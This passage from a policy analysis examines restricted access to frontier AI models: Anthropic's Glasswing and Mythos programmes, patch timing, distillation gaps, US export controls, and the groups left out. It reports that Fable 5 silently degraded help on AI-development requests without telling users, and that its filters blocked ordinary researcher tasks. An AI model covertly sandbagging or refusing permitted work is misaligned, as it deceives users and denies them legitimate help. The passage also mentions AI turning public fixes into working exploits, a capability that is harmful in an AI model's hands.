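Cornelißen treats the ledger's 217 fixes as a subset of the dashboard's 629, which makes the dashboard's number the better count of repairs. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November, but the dashboard's count rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Even so, 629 patches for 5,087 reports is only about one in eight.

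Some of the reports were poor. According to Garrity, among flaws that a maintainer had also rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers agreed on only 51.3%. If Glasswing's partners also relied on Claude's ratings, their 10,000 flaws may include many less serious ones. By November, the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were of low severity.

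VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had exaggerated the danger. But a successful head start for defenders would also leave few flaws exploited, and the figure doesn't show whether the rest were never useful to attackers or were fixed in time.

### What a few months are worth for patching

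Security researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A flaw that a partner found on the day Glasswing launched would have reached that deadline on 6 July, nearly four weeks after Fable 5 went on sale. The head start was longer if measured to GLM-5.3's announcement, but even then only flaws found by 16 May had the full 90 days.

Many repairs took much less than 90 days. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, though this presumably covers only the 75 flaws that maintainers had patched by then, out of 530 reported.

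The best evidence that timing matters comes from an experiment with Firefox. Mozilla publishes fixes in its source code before the updated browser reaches users, and an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw behind it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 do this, and it produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. Publishing a fix is therefore safer while attackers lack such a model, and a few months of restriction let defenders publish many fixes in that time.

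Defenders' limited capacity to review and patch flaws restricts how much they can use the extra time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 candidate flaws by October but had enough people to review only about 6,000. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. At the autumn's rate of about 208 patches in eight weeks, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch. The actual time should be shorter, since many of the reports were recent and some will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms. But two more months at that rate would have produced only about 200 more patches for open-source software.

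Companies that repair their own code move faster. In Claude Security's first three weeks, its customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Opus 4.7, a generally available model. That supports giving defenders good tools quickly. It is weaker support for withholding the strongest model from everyone else, because these customers patched the flaws without it.

### What they are worth against competitors

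A restriction that delays copying also delays the provider's sales to the public. If Anthropic waits $W$ days before selling a model to the public, and a distiller needs another $C + R$ days to copy it, Anthropic has the public market to itself for $C + R$ days, the same as if it had sold the model to everyone at once. The only commercial gain during the wait comes from vetted customers, and for Mythos Preview Anthropic paid much of their bill in credits.

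Leicht estimates that fast followers such as DeepSeek are six to nine months behind the leaders, which he considers too short a lead to recover the cost of research. Holding back the release does not extend a provider's period of exclusive sales. To gain more time, the provider would need to lengthen $C$ and $R$, for instance by protecting reasoning traces.

For routine work, a lead of a few months may hardly matter. In July, Axios quoted the head of a software company as saying that businesses were turning to open-weight models because the leading ones were "too expensive". An investor expected open models to eventually handle 95% of companies' requests. These businesses are comparing prices, and Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much per token as Claude Opus 5.5.

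While its lead lasts, the provider can still charge more to customers who need the best model for difficult work. But those customers can get nearly all of the model's ability by buying Fable 5.2, so the restriction protects a lead mainly in hacking and biology, which are small markets compared with programming and office work.

The case for restricting a model to allow time for patching is stronger than the competitive case. Defenders can make permanent software repairs in a few months, while a provider that withholds a model for that long mostly just delays its sales.

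### What would measure the effect on distillation

Measuring how many days a rival loses by waiting for a restricted model's answers requires a comparison over time, which training a student model with and without those answers wouldn't provide. If restrictions slow copying, open-weight models should have fallen further behind in exploit writing than in ordinary programming since April 2026.

Existing estimates allow a rough version of this comparison.

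| Ability | Before the restrictions | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| General (Epoch AI) | About 3 months (October 2025) | About 4 months (May 2026) |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (July 2026) |

The gap was wider in cybersecurity than in general capabilities well before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and it has not grown since, so the wider gap now is not evidence that the restriction worked. But it is too early to conclude much from this comparison, because the July cyber figure rests on GLM-5.2, which AISI matched to closed models from before April, and Epoch AI averaged its general figure over models released since January.

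Better evidence comes from AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defences, although neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic never sold Mythos 5's hacking skills to the public, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, matched them on these tests 148 days after Mythos 5's release. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Restricting those skills for the whole period did not visibly widen the gap, though it might have narrowed without the restriction.

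To measure the delay more precisely, researchers would need to run the same private tests in restricted and unrestricted fields on every major open-weight model at release. They would also need providers' records of when each distiller gained access to each model and how much output it collected. Providers could produce clearer evidence by releasing different abilities on different dates, chosen partly at random, and comparing how soon rivals matched each one. No provider has announced such an experiment, and it would be hard to justify for the most dangerous abilities. It would be easier to justify for ordinary ones, such as a new data analysis skill, because a few weeks' delay would lose the provider some sales but put nobody at risk.

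## Who is left out

Many people without access to a model reserved for vetted customers lose little, because Anthropic sells them the same underlying model under the name Fable. Those who do lose something work in security or biology, study AI, or need the model in the weeks or months before a public version exists.

### Allied governments and banks

For the first two months of Project Glasswing, foreign organisations were left out mainly because Anthropic chose the members itself and chose mostly American ones. On 21 April, two weeks after the launch, Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, argued that "all relevant institutions" should have access to avoid distorting competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). JPMorganChase, a launch partner, could search its own systems with Mythos Preview, while a German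 competitor facing the same attackers could not. Nagel's colleague Michael Theurer wanted European governments to press Anthropic or the Trump administration for access, according to it-daily's *Bundesbank pushes EU to demand access to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

In May euro area banks still had no access to Mythos. Frank Elderson, vice-chair of the European Central Bank's supervisory board, called the model a game-changer in the ECB's *Market fragmentation is banks' real constraint* (2026), but added that "lack of access is not an excuse for inaction". He told banks to look for flaws with the AI tools they already had and to repair even minor ones at once, because Mythos can combine several small flaws into a serious attack. The ECB planned to ask American banks with access to share what they had learned, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*.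 A European bank could learn from them what kinds of flaws to expect, but it would still have to find the flaws in its own code.

Payment Expert (2026) reported that George Osborne, the former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for governments, wrote to the European Commission and EU member states to offer support.

Anthropic's expansion of 2 June met some of these requests. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes a list of fourteen countries, including France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. But the expansion added only about 150 members across more than fifteen countries, an average of fewer than ten per country. Japan's government confirmed that it and some financial institutions had access. According to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026), the government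 counts fifteen industries as critical infrastructure and wouldn't disclose whether companies outside finance had received access. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reports that a small number of organisations in India got the model, but could not name them.

The US directive against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came ten days later. The European Commission responded that such controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported calls in South Korea for the country to develop its own foundation model and use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage. Washington relented on 26 June, first for American organisations, more than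 100 of them according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026).

During the gap, Sakana AI of Tokyo and 360 Security of Beijing launched models that they presented as alternatives to Mythos and Fable (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). The launch announcements are not evidence that either model was as good.

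The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, did not get Mythos 5 until September. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported the confirmation on 10 September, 93 days after the model's release. OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. Most allied governments that asked for Mythos eventually got some access, but it came late and covered only a few organisations. The June directive showed that they could lose it overnight.

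### Foreign nationals in the United States

The June directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, but its effect on them was partly hidden because Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. A provider that could check citizenship would have had to sort each customer's staff by it. A security team of twenty with four foreign members would have had to keep those four from using its best tool or do without it.

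The exemption of 26 June spared foreign employees of approved organisations that choice, and the rule itself ended four days later. Some employers may still prefer citizens for jobs that depend on a frontier model, in case the rule returns, though this is only a guess.

### Start-ups and smaller AI developers

Security start-ups without one of Anthropic's recognised credentials can't get Red Team Access until they have been registered for a year. Until then, even excellent testers are limited to Defense Access, while their established competitors can use Mythos to develop exploits. Anthropic can't easily drop the rule, because it also hinders front companies.

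Smaller AI developers have a different complaint, about the US government's unpublished framework for new models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that officials went through it with only a handful of companies. The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Some observers thought this would help companies trying to catch up, since they'd face fewer obstacles. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that the government had reviewed, and developers of open models weren't sure whether they could submit theirs for review.

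So far there is more evidence for the first view. Businesses were turning to open-weight models in the summer because the leading closed ones cost too much, and the lack of a government review doesn't seem to have deterred them. The fear is more plausible for sales to banks, hospitals and public agencies, which may have to justify their choices to an auditor. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, predicts that early-access arrangements with the US government will protect the AI companies that have them from competitors and help them win public contracts.

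### Researchers outside the companies

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it restricted work on LLM development as well as security and biology. According to the documentation, the model would identify "requests targeting frontier LLM development" and make its help less effective without telling the user (Willison, 2026). Those affected included open-source researchers as well as AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). Within two days Anthropic apologised and promised to make these safeguards visible, but it kept them in place.

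Making the refusals visible solved the worst part of the problem, since a researcher who sees one can turn to another model, but the refusals remained. Lambert, in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, argued that Anthropic should have set up a programme giving academics and nonprofit researchers access without the safeguards. One reader, who works on language models for genomes and so risks setting off the biology filters too, replied that they wouldn't even try to use Fable.

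*Model access for third-parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the summer of 2026, makes a broader case. It concerns the gap between the models that a leading company's employees can use and the ones available to outside safety researchers, auditors, academic laboratories and people working on defences against cyberattacks and pandemics. The post lists five possible causes, beginning with the one its author expects to matter most:

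- The company never releases its best model, or supplies it only to partners such as the military.
- It releases the model months after its own staff start using it.
- It adds safeguards that don't bind its staff.
- It charges more, or allows less use, than outsiders' work requires.
- It doesn't let outsiders train the model further for their own tasks.

Several safety researchers reported problems with safeguards in comments responding to an author who had seen no such complaints and thought safeguards were not yet a problem. A researcher at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep an untrustworthy AI system from doing damage, wrote that cyber safeguards had recently been "a huge issue" for that work, even on the older Opus 4.8. A strategy researcher at Forethought, another nonprofit, had used Fable for about five days and found that it blocked ordinary tasks such as reviewing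 documents. Another commenter got a refusal after asking about a Forethought article's point about how little training the human brain gets. Nobody was sure whether the biology filter or the AI-development filter caused that refusal.

One commenter also reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had no access to Fable without the AI-development filters. METR measures how well AI can do AI research, and a staff member there commented that always working under Fable's safeguards would be "pretty bad" for those measurements. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had given METR a version without safeguards to test.

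These few comments come from people who chose to speak up, and some had used Fable only briefly. Anthropic has also made its cyber and biology filters more precise since then. But it offers Mythos 5.2 through programmes for cyber defenders and life scientists, and each programme leaves the safeguards for other fields in place. A researcher whose question about training an AI system sets off a filter fits neither programme.

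Studying a model also takes a different kind of access from using it as an assistant. One commenter pointed out that a researcher who wants to know why a model misbehaves may need to train it further, examine its internal calculations, or write the start of its answer and see how it continues. An ordinary API account wouldn't allow the first two, even with the filters removed. In earlier years, some outsiders got access to unreleased models by doing little more than messaging someone at the company. Another commenter thought a similar favour might now need the government's approval.

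### Why the same lag costs more as progress speeds up

Let $U(T)$ be how many times faster research goes at time $T$ with the best internal model than without AI. If outsiders get each model after a lag of $\delta$, the insiders' advantage is

$$\frac{U(T)}{U(T-\delta)}$$

If the speed-up from AI doubles every three months, an outsider three months behind always works at half the insider's speed. If each doubling takes less time than the last, more doublings fit into the same three-month delay, and the outsider's speed becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of the insider's.

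*Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from the AI Futures model, a forecast of AI progress. The numbers in the table are all outputs of that model or the author's reading of it, not measurements.

| Date and stage in the forecast | Speed-up with the newest internal model | With a model 3 months older | With a model 6 months older |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028: AI automates coding | 2.8-fold | Perhaps 2-fold | Perhaps 1.5-fold |
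| February 2029: AI outperforms top human experts | 84-fold | 9-fold | 3.3-fold |
| May 2029: superintelligence | 1,700-fold | 84-fold | 9-fold |

In February 2029, a software project that would take 84 weeks without AI takes an insider one week and an outsider whose access lags by three months more than nine weeks. The insider's advantage from the same lag grows from 1.4-fold in June 2028 to about 20-fold in May 2029. The outsider would still be far more productive than anyone is today, but outsiders are supposed to check systems that insiders are building much faster.

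The author expects the table to overstate the gap, because AI will probably speed up outsiders' work less than it speeds up software research. For example, a policy analyst who spends half the week persuading officials can't do that part of the job 84 times as fast with any model. The result also depends on the lag, which the post puts at three to six months from when a company's own staff get the model. Anthropic gave vetted customers Mythos Preview 63 days before it put Fable 5 on sale, but that period starts later than the post's lag does. The general point holds for any forecast in which the speed-up grows at an increasing rate, but not for one in which it grows steadily or levels off.

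A reply to the post gives a reason to worry even for people who trust the leading company. Safety researchers at every other company would also lack access to its best model, and some of its own employees might lose access if it confined the model to a small team. Most good safety research could then happen without the best tools.

The post's bleaker predictions have not yet come true. Its author gave about a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last that nearly anyone could buy, and Anthropic has since put two more versions of Fable on general sale. Anthropic's November pause on general releases makes the prediction harder to dismiss for the next generation of models.

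### People who never use the model

Open-source maintainers are often volunteers, with no company or security team to list on an application. Since October, individuals with a paid subscription have been able to apply for Anthropic's lowest cyber tier, so the formal barrier is now fairly low, but maintainers are short of time. By early November, thousands of Anthropic's vulnerability reports to maintainers were still waiting for a patch, and a maintainer who can't keep up with those gains little from a tool that finds more vulnerabilities.

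A small hospital or water company may have one person in charge of all its computers, who couldn't meet the requirements for the higher tiers and wouldn't have time to use a model that writes exploits. Such organizations also run mostly software that other companies wrote.

The best defence of selective access is that giving a supplier access can also protect its customers. Anthropic chose its June members based on how much damage an attack on their code could do, and many were suppliers. If a supplier's software runs in 3,000 hospitals, one membership lets the supplier find a flaw and send all 3,000 a fix, without any of them having to apply. Giving that membership to one of the hospitals instead would protect far fewer patients. The argument holds even if Anthropic has overestimated how many people such attacks could affect.

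This protection has gaps. A fix helps only after the hospital installs it, and Elderson warned that Mythos can turn a published fix into an attack within hours. A hospital that updates its systems once a month could therefore be in more danger after its supplier releases a fix than before. Suppliers' patches also do not correct weak passwords or badly configured networks. RUSI worries that attention to frontier models distracts from basic measures like login controls and resistance to phishing, which the hospital could improve without access to Mythos.

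### Leicht's forecast of staged access

Leicht predicted in the spring that selective access would become normal. US security agencies would get a new model first. They might use it to fix their own systems or attack an adversary's, and they might delay its release. American defenders and perhaps a few foreign ones would come next, then firms that had passed strict customer checks. Consumers, small start-ups and many governments would get the model last, and mostly through chatbots and other finished products. Everyone would get full API access only when the next generation was already going through the same stages.

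The June executive order closely resembles the first two stages, but the later stages have been much looser than Leicht expected. Anyone can buy Fable through the API, and an independent bug hunter can apply for Mythos.

Leicht thinks staged access would hurt the economy because nobody knows in advance what a new model is good for. People find out by trying, and start-ups try things that large firms don't. If only established companies had access, they would miss some of those uses or find them later. This loss is hard to observe because it consists of products that nobody built. It's probably small while the public version does most of what the restricted one can, but it would be much larger if a whole model stayed restricted for a year.

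The geopolitical harms Leicht describes are more speculative. Countries with frontier access could become much richer and safer than the rest, and he says unequal industrial revolutions have led to mass migration, war and unstable democracies. He also expects the US government to use access as leverage in trade disputes, just as it has used intelligence sharing. All of this depends on AI becoming as important as he believes it will.

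A nearer consequence, according to RUSI, is that countries unsure of American models will look elsewhere. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models in Africa and Latin America. The restrictions can't have caused all such efforts, because Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a regional model, in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. But the June cut-off gave governments that already wanted independence a much stronger argument for funding it.

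### How fair the selection is

RUSI asks who sets the tiers in any tiered system, on what published criteria, and what recourse excluded people have. Anthropic's lower cyber tiers do reasonably well on the first two questions. A rejected start-up can read the requirements and see that it needs another certified tester. The trusted-partner scheme does badly on all three, because its rules are secret and officials have published no list.

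RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office written powers to demand information about a model and to evaluate it. The comparison is useful but limited, because those powers cover a regulator's access and don't set out how a bank could become an early customer.

Unpublished arrangements can also be unfair between researchers, because a small group can hardly request an exception if it doesn't know that exceptions exist. In the LessWrong discussion, people disagreed about whether evaluators should disclose special access to a model. One person thought silence was reasonable because companies might stop granting such access if every other group then asked for it. Another replied that safety organisations were making the companies' arguments for them.

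Early members keep an advantage, too. Existing Glasswing members moved into Anthropic's top tier in October, while newcomers have to pass the joint review with the US government. Anthropic had picked some of those members for Glasswing in April, before it published any criteria. Large companies also have lawyers and lobbyists to help them get onto a list, as Leicht points out, and they can more easily withstand a refusal.

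Appeals are the weakest part of the system. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply, but reapplying doesn't help if the reviewer was wrong. Critics of the government's scheme want more outside control. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that oversight of frontier AI belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". Such an agency could hear appeals, but it would need people cleared to see the classified reasons for some refusals.

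### Remedies

Anthropic's main offer to open-source projects is the Defender Advantage Fund, announced in August. Anthropic is providing $35 million in credits to organizations that help maintainers patch flaws, automate scanning and patching, or make projects resistant to whole classes of attack. At current undiscounted Mythos prices, that would pay for about 58 million long exchanges with a programming agent. But the fund would come to $350 each if divided among just 100,000 of the organizations and people that Anthropic expects to need advanced cyber tools. Anthropic is starting with a few large grants instead.

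Credits also can't pay a volunteer to review a patch. Anthropic earlier donated money to open-source security groups, but only $4 million. The fund will help most where a model can replace human work, for instance by confirming that a reported flaw is real before a maintainer sees it. Making a project resistant to a whole class of attack would be even better, because it would prevent future reports.

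Tools that deliver only finished results suit hospitals and utilities better than a place on the list of vetted customers would. But Anthropic's scanner examines code that the customer owns, and a small hospital may own hardly any. Other companies' security products that use Mythos to sort alerts or suggest repairs should reach more hospitals and utilities. Neither kind of tool helps a safety researcher, who needs to ask the model questions that no product designer planned for.

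A researcher tier like the one Lambert proposes would fill that gap. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that the added danger would be small if, for example, one outsider had access for every five employees. With 1,000 employees and 200 outsiders, all equally likely to leak, the expected number of leaks rises by 20%. If small nonprofits have weaker security and each outsider is three times as likely to leak as an employee, the increase is 60%, which is still tolerable if the risk from employees is low.

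Choosing the researchers would be harder, because AI safety research has no equivalent of the existing certificates that Wybitul's proposal for biology relies on. A company could easily approve a few well-known organisations, but a doctoral student at a little-known university would still lack access. The provider would also have to decide which applicants to trust not to build a rival model, since the knowledge that helps someone study how a model learns can help them build one. Lambert, for example, has led work on open models that compete with commercial ones.

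Publishing the criteria for trusted partners would take very little effort by comparison. A utility could then find out whether it qualifies, and outsiders could check whether officials had followed their own rules. Publication wouldn't create more places, and it would help refused applicants little unless they also received written reasons and a second reviewer looked at their case.

Leicht proposes that allied governments offer American companies cheap energy or other favourable terms for building data centres, in return for contracts guaranteeing access to the companies' frontier models. A company that broke its contract would lose the power supply to an expensive data centre. If the US government ordered a company to break its contract, Leicht expects the company would lobby hard against the order.

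An ally's threat to cut off power to data centres would have done little against the June directive. The directive took effect at once and threatened criminal penalties, so no company would have defied it to protect a data centre. Lobbying might have shortened the controls, but they lasted only eighteen days, and an ally that cut off the power in that time would have made it harder to restore its own service. The threat should work better against a slow policy, such as a rule that American customers always come first, because companies would have months to fight it. Only countries with energy and land to offer can make this threat. A poorer country without them would depend on older models, open-weight models, or whatever access its allies chose to share.
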